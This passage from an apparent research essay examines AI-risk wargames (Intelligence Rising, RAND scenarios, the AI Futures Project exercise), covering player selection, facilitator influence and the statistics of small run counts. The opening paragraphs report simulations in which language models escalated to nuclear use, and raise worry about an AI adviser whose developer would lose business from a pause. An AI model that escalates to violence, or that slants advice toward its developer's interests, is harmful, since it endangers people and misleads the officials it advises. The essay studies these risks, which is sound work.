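The evidence is more useful for judging models as advisers, because researchers can test the same model that a government uses. For example, Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had agreed to let the US military use its model Grok in classified systems.

When a language model advises a government, its sensitivity to wording matters in itself. If two officials describe the same crisis in different words and receive opposite advice, the government has a problem whether or not human advisers would have agreed. A ministry that tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline would have seen a restrained model and might have missed its readiness to use nuclear weapons when time was short.

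The opponent's model may matter too. When GPT-5.2 played itself in Payne's simulation, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and their game ended in seven. Each model played itself only once, so these games can't establish a pattern, but they are a reason for governments to test models against each other as well as alone.

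Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Officials would more likely ask them for advice and could reject it, whereas the models in his games and in Rivera and colleagues' simulations acted alone. Rivera and colleagues worry that officials might come to follow such advice with little thought. Rautenbach's proposed experiment, in which only some human players have an AI adviser, could measure how often players do this. In a version about the AI race, the players could be officials deciding whether to pause AI development, advised by a model whose developer would lose business from a pause.

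## How players, facilitators and chance change the outcome

Organisers of the AI exercises have had to draw conclusions from fairly few runs, because a group of people plays a crisis only once, whereas a language model can repeat it a thousand times. The runs also differed in their players, facilitators and dice rolls.

| Exercise | Players per run | Runs | Who decides results | What players can do | Record |
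| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence Rising, 2020–2024 | Usually 8–12 | 43 | Facilitator and dice | Free-form actions, plus research on a fixed technology tree | Forms for 17 games, some client reports, facilitators' recollections |
| Robot Insurgency | 11–14 | 4 | Nobody (fixed script) | Discuss and advise | Notes on each run |
| Two Moonshots | 10–16 | 6 | Nobody (fixed script) | Discuss and advise | Notes on each run |
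| Viral Uplift | About 12 | 10 | Nobody (fixed script) | Discuss and advise | Notes on each run |
| RAND Europe's FlowGPT sessions | 15–20 | 3 | Nobody (fixed script) | Discuss and advise | Combined findings |
| Ottawa scenario workshop | About 30 | 1 | Nobody | Discuss | Report without speakers' identities |
| AI Futures Project exercise | 8–14 | More than 30 | Facilitator, sometimes with dice | Free-form actions | Scattered accounts by organisers and players |

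Players have the most freedom in Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's exercise, which also have the least complete records. Smith and colleagues explain that RAND gives its American sessions a dedicated notetaker, but players in those sessions only give advice, so they make no moves whose results could be recorded. The Ottawa workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so Cass-Beggs and da Mota couldn't report whether the intelligence officials were gloomier than the AI researchers.

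### Who comes to play

Players came to Intelligence Rising by word of mouth, and most were already interested in AI. Five of the 43 games took place at conferences, all run by the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible and often see AI as a leading threat to humanity. Existing groups arranged the other 38 games. Nineteen of these groups were students or people on courses, seven were think tanks or charities, and four were AI companies. There is no category for governments, but the three groups listed as "other" could include one.

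In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this expertise made the games more realistic. The players' backgrounds also affect how to interpret some of the results. For example, almost every game had a team that championed AI safety, which is unsurprising when so many of the players already cared about it.

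No team delayed deployment over an imminent danger. The same selection of players makes this result more convincing, because if people who worry about AI wouldn't wait, a random group of executives probably wouldn't have either. However, players who came expecting a catastrophe may have been keener than most to act one out, which would weaken this argument.

The players who represented Washington and Beijing in those 38 games were often colleagues or classmates who would meet again afterward, which should have made it easier for them to trust each other than it is for two governments. This makes the scarcity of treaties more striking and the few games that ended well less encouraging.

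A game's length also affects who can attend. Intelligence Rising takes four to five hours, or about three in an abbreviated version, and Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts to shorten it had failed. Few people who run a government department can spare an afternoon. RAND keeps its sessions short partly so that a wider range of people can take part. Even so, the four runs of Robot Insurgency had very different players.

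| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government, and 11 of those 17 were in the fourth run. In the third run, nine of the 12 people advising the president were junior analysts. All four groups wanted to find out quickly who was behind the attack, so government experience doesn't seem to have affected that finding much.

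Who was in each group might have mattered for other findings. Two groups discussed how the public would react, but Smith and colleagues don't say which two. If they were the groups with three principals each, the concern may come from people who have had to face the public in a crisis. If they were the other two, it may be a worry that analysts have and officials don't.

RAND began its search for players with officials whose current or most recent office dealt with AI policy. It then added people from other national security agencies and people recommended by the first invitees or by its own AI experts. An official who thinks AGI is hype is unlikely to come up in such a search, and may decline if invited. Players in Two Moonshots did question the company's claim to have built AGI, but a real cabinet could include a treasury secretary who thinks the whole subject is a waste of time. The exercises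 provide little evidence of how the other members would deal with that person.

### Playing somebody else's government

The players in one online game of Intelligence Rising later wrote down what they had done and why. The person playing China made friendly gestures in public while secretly building up cyber power. When copying a treaty draft in a hurry, this player also left out a line that would have banned hacking and reduced China's cyber power by one point. The American player signed the treaty without noticing the omission.

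The person playing China thought this was roughly how Chinese officials behave abroad, but suspected that the portrayal had been too calculating about global influence, and guessed that real Chinese politicians care more about holding on to power at home. Wolfe similarly found that ChatGPT could underplay leaders' psychology and the regime's incentives when it played Russia. Nobody played the leader's domestic rivals in either game, so neither the person nor ChatGPT had much reason to think about them.

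An American player in the online game couldn't decide whether to act as a Kamala Harris administration really would or as an altruist who had somehow got into the government, and switched between the two throughout the game. The treaty that the American team negotiated therefore reflected both what the player thought such an administration would do and what the player wished it would do.

Of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States, six in continental Europe, one in Singapore and none in China. The other eight were entirely online. An implausible Chinese move will go unchallenged if no one in a game knows how Beijing makes decisions.

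Players face a similar difficulty when they have to speak for a newly elected US president whom they dislike. They might play the president as destructive, or be so wary of caricature that they make the president implausibly moderate. Either tendency could help explain why Republican presidents varied so much in Intelligence Rising.

The choice of player can noticeably change how often a treaty survives. Suppose the president's party loses one election in three and always keeps its own treaty when it wins. Suppose also that when it loses, the new president keeps the treaty 20 per cent of the time if played by an opponent of the new president's party, and 50 per cent of the time if played by a supporter. The treaty then survives the election in 73 per cent of games with opponents in the role and 83 per cent with supporters, even though the rules and dice are the same.

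Organisers can recruit players with different political loyalties. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI* cites five tabletop exercises about an authoritarian president, which Barton Gellman of the Brennan Center for Justice organised. Their 175 players included Republicans, Democrats and independents, among them veterans of the first Trump administration and of earlier administrations of both parties. A former Trump official might portray a Republican president too kindly, but could tell the other players when a move was absurd. No organiser of the AI exercises appears to have published the players' party loyalties.

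Finding people to play the Chinese government is much harder. Bloomfield suggests recruiting nationals of the country concerned, which would help, but a Chinese student in London may know little more about the Politburo than the other players do.

### The facilitator's part

Avin facilitated 20 of the 43 games, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, some of them together. Their degrees are in the history and philosophy of science, computer science and management information systems, but many of their rulings were about what Congress, the Chinese army or foreign governments would do. They recruited new facilitators through their professional networks, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this limits diversity.

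In the online game, Alphabet openly broke the treaty by starting work on human-level AI. China's player had considered responding only with anonymous cyberattacks until the facilitator mentioned in a private call that other countries would condone military force. China then attacked Alphabet's headquarters in California, and the American president retaliated with nuclear weapons. The players chose both attacks, but China might not have attacked without the facilitator's remark.

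Alphabet's player had wanted to do the research in secret but hadn't understood how secret actions worked. The facilitator later wrote that Alphabet could plausibly have kept the project hidden, and that dice should have decided whether it did, but that the move had come as a surprise. The route to nuclear war in this game therefore depended partly on a misunderstood rule and an improvised ruling, so the ending alone doesn't show that AI treaties lead to nuclear war.

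RAND's facilitators can influence the outcome by spending ten minutes on one option and two on another, although they don't decide what a move achieves. Players may also defer to someone acting as the national security adviser.

Military wargamers have studied how organisers can mislead themselves and others. In *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017) list three conditions present in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the researchers think they already know the answer, they are under career pressure, and they work in a field where nobody expects to repeat an experiment exactly. The group considers all three clearly present in wargaming, but adds that this doesn't prove that any game is deceptive.

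People who run AI exercises often have strong views about the dangers of AI, and no two free-form games are alike, so at least two of these conditions apply to AI exercises. Even honest organisers can be wrong for the same reasons. The designers of Intelligence Rising admit to "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions".

Downes-Martin and colleagues recommend written adjudication rules and an independent board to review everything from the assumptions to the analysis. They also advise putting a game's sponsor on the opposing team and never letting the sponsor adjudicate. Designers of an AI exercise could take a similar precaution by asking someone sceptical of AI risk to rule on some of the moves. If those games ended in disaster about as often as games adjudicated only by the designers, critics would find it harder to blame the designers for the outcome.

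Organisers also change their scripts between runs. RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency and its suggested courses of action to sharpen the discussion, based on earlier sessions. This is sensible if the aim is a useful meeting, but it can mean that results from different groups are no longer independent evidence. For example, if the first group struggled with shutting down robots and RAND then made that choice clearer for the next three, those groups would discuss shutdowns partly because the first group had.

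The fourth group had both the latest script and by far the most officials, so if its advice differed from the first group's, the cause could be the script, the people or luck. Even if the first two groups agreed and the last two both took the opposite view, that would prove little, because it would happen one time in eight if every group had an even chance of recommending mobilisation.

### How much a few runs can show

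Groups given the same briefing still make different choices. In Green's test, the groups playing British Steel's managers split ten to seven. The AI Futures Project's exercise adds more variation by drawing the AI's goals at random. Single runs of its cautious-America and cautious-China variants ended differently, but that would happen half the time even if the humans had a 50% chance of winning in each variant.

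Predd and colleagues summarised six runs of Two Moonshots. Even if all six groups had asked for the same thing, this would not show that nearly every such group would. If only 61 per cent of groups would ask for it, all six would still do so about one time in 20, because 0.61⁶ is about 0.05. Any lower rate would make that result less than 5 per cent likely, so 61 per cent is the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound. For *n* independent runs with a unanimous result, the bound is 0.05 to the power 1/*n*.

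| Exercise with this many runs | Runs | Lower bound for something that happened every time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal China | 1 | 5% |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 47% |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 61% |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 74% |
| AI Futures Project exercise, all versions | 30 | 90% |

By Girven's count, RAND had run each scenario fewer than six times on average. RAND has since run many more sessions, but they narrow the range of plausible outcomes for a particular scenario only if many of them repeated it. Once individual scenarios have enough runs, Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends that could help them judge which policies are best.

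The same reasoning applies to events that never occurred in the games. If a team would delay deployment in a share *p* of games, the chance of seeing no delay in 43 independent games is (1 − *p*)⁴³. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 7 per cent, so the record is compatible with a delay in roughly one game in 14. Based on the 17 forms alone, without the facilitators' memories, the rate could be as high as 16 per cent.

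These figures are valid only if the games are independent, and games with the same facilitator are not. Suppose a facilitator runs *m* games, the result of each has variance σ², and any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their total would be *m*σ² if the games were independent, but each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs adds another ρσ². The total variance is therefore *m*σ² multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Statisticians call this multiplier the design effect. Dividing the number of games by the design effect gives the number of independent games that would be equally informative.

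Three facilitators ran 43 games, so *m* is about 14.3 if each shared game counts once. Nobody has measured ρ, and the values below are only illustrations.

| Correlation between one facilitator's games (ρ) | Equivalent number of independent games | Upper bound for something that never happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 43 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 26 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 23% |
| 1 | 3 | 63% |

With a ρ of 0.2, the 43 games provide about as much information as 12 independent ones. Even if delays happened in almost a quarter of such games, the observed result wouldn't be very surprising. That would weaken the finding, but most groups like these still wouldn't wait.

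ρ probably varies by finding. It may be low for the decision to deploy, which players make themselves, and higher for the success of cyberattacks, whose odds the facilitator sets. The calculation also leaves out the shared lessons and rulebook, which made games similar even when they had different facilitators.

Running more games does not correct for the choice of players. Suppose groups of officials would agree to a pause in 40 per cent of games, and groups of people who worry about AI would do so in 50 per cent. An organiser who wants to estimate the officials' rate but recruits only worried groups will get a figure near 50 per cent. After 43 independent games, the margin of error is about 15 points, so the range of 35 to 65 per cent still includes the officials' rate. After 4,300 games, the estimate is still about 10 points too high, but the margin is 1.5 points, so the range no longer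 includes the officials' rate.

Ten games with officials would therefore do more to correct this error than another thousand with the usual players. If officials are unavailable, organisers could at least compare games whose players started out worried about AI with games whose players did not. A large difference would be a reason not to apply the average to a real cabinet.

### A better record

Organisers could fix several of these problems without running more games. For each run, they could record:

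- the version of the script, with every change since the previous run
- how they recruited the players and who declined
- each player's role, occupation, nationality, party and views on AI before the game
- who facilitated, and any advice they gave to a single team
- the odds of each uncertain action, written down before the roll
- rulings that the facilitator made without dice, and the main alternative
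- players' reasons, in their own words, before they learned the result

The odds of a safe ending before the final roll can be more informative than the result of the roll. Suppose ten careful groups each reach a 70 per cent chance of a safe ending and ten reckless groups each reach 50 per cent. The careful groups would still have no more safe endings than the reckless ones about a quarter of the time, because of luck in the final roll. Recording the odds would reveal the difference, provided that the facilitators had set them consistently.

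Organisers could easily test whether facilitators judge moves consistently by giving several of them the same written descriptions of 20 moves from old games and asking each one separately for the odds of success. If one facilitator gave a cyberattack a 30 per cent chance and another gave it 60, their games would differ even with identical players. Randomly assigning facilitators to groups would then help show how much these differences affect the way games end.

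Officials may speak less freely if they think that readers could identify them from a detailed record. A description such as "former deputy secretary, Republican" might identify someone in a group of 11. RAND avoids much of this risk by publishing only the number of players in each category. It could also report the run in which each point came up, so that readers could tell whether the group full of officials or the group full of junior analysts had raised it. Independent reviewers could see the more sensitive details in confidence.
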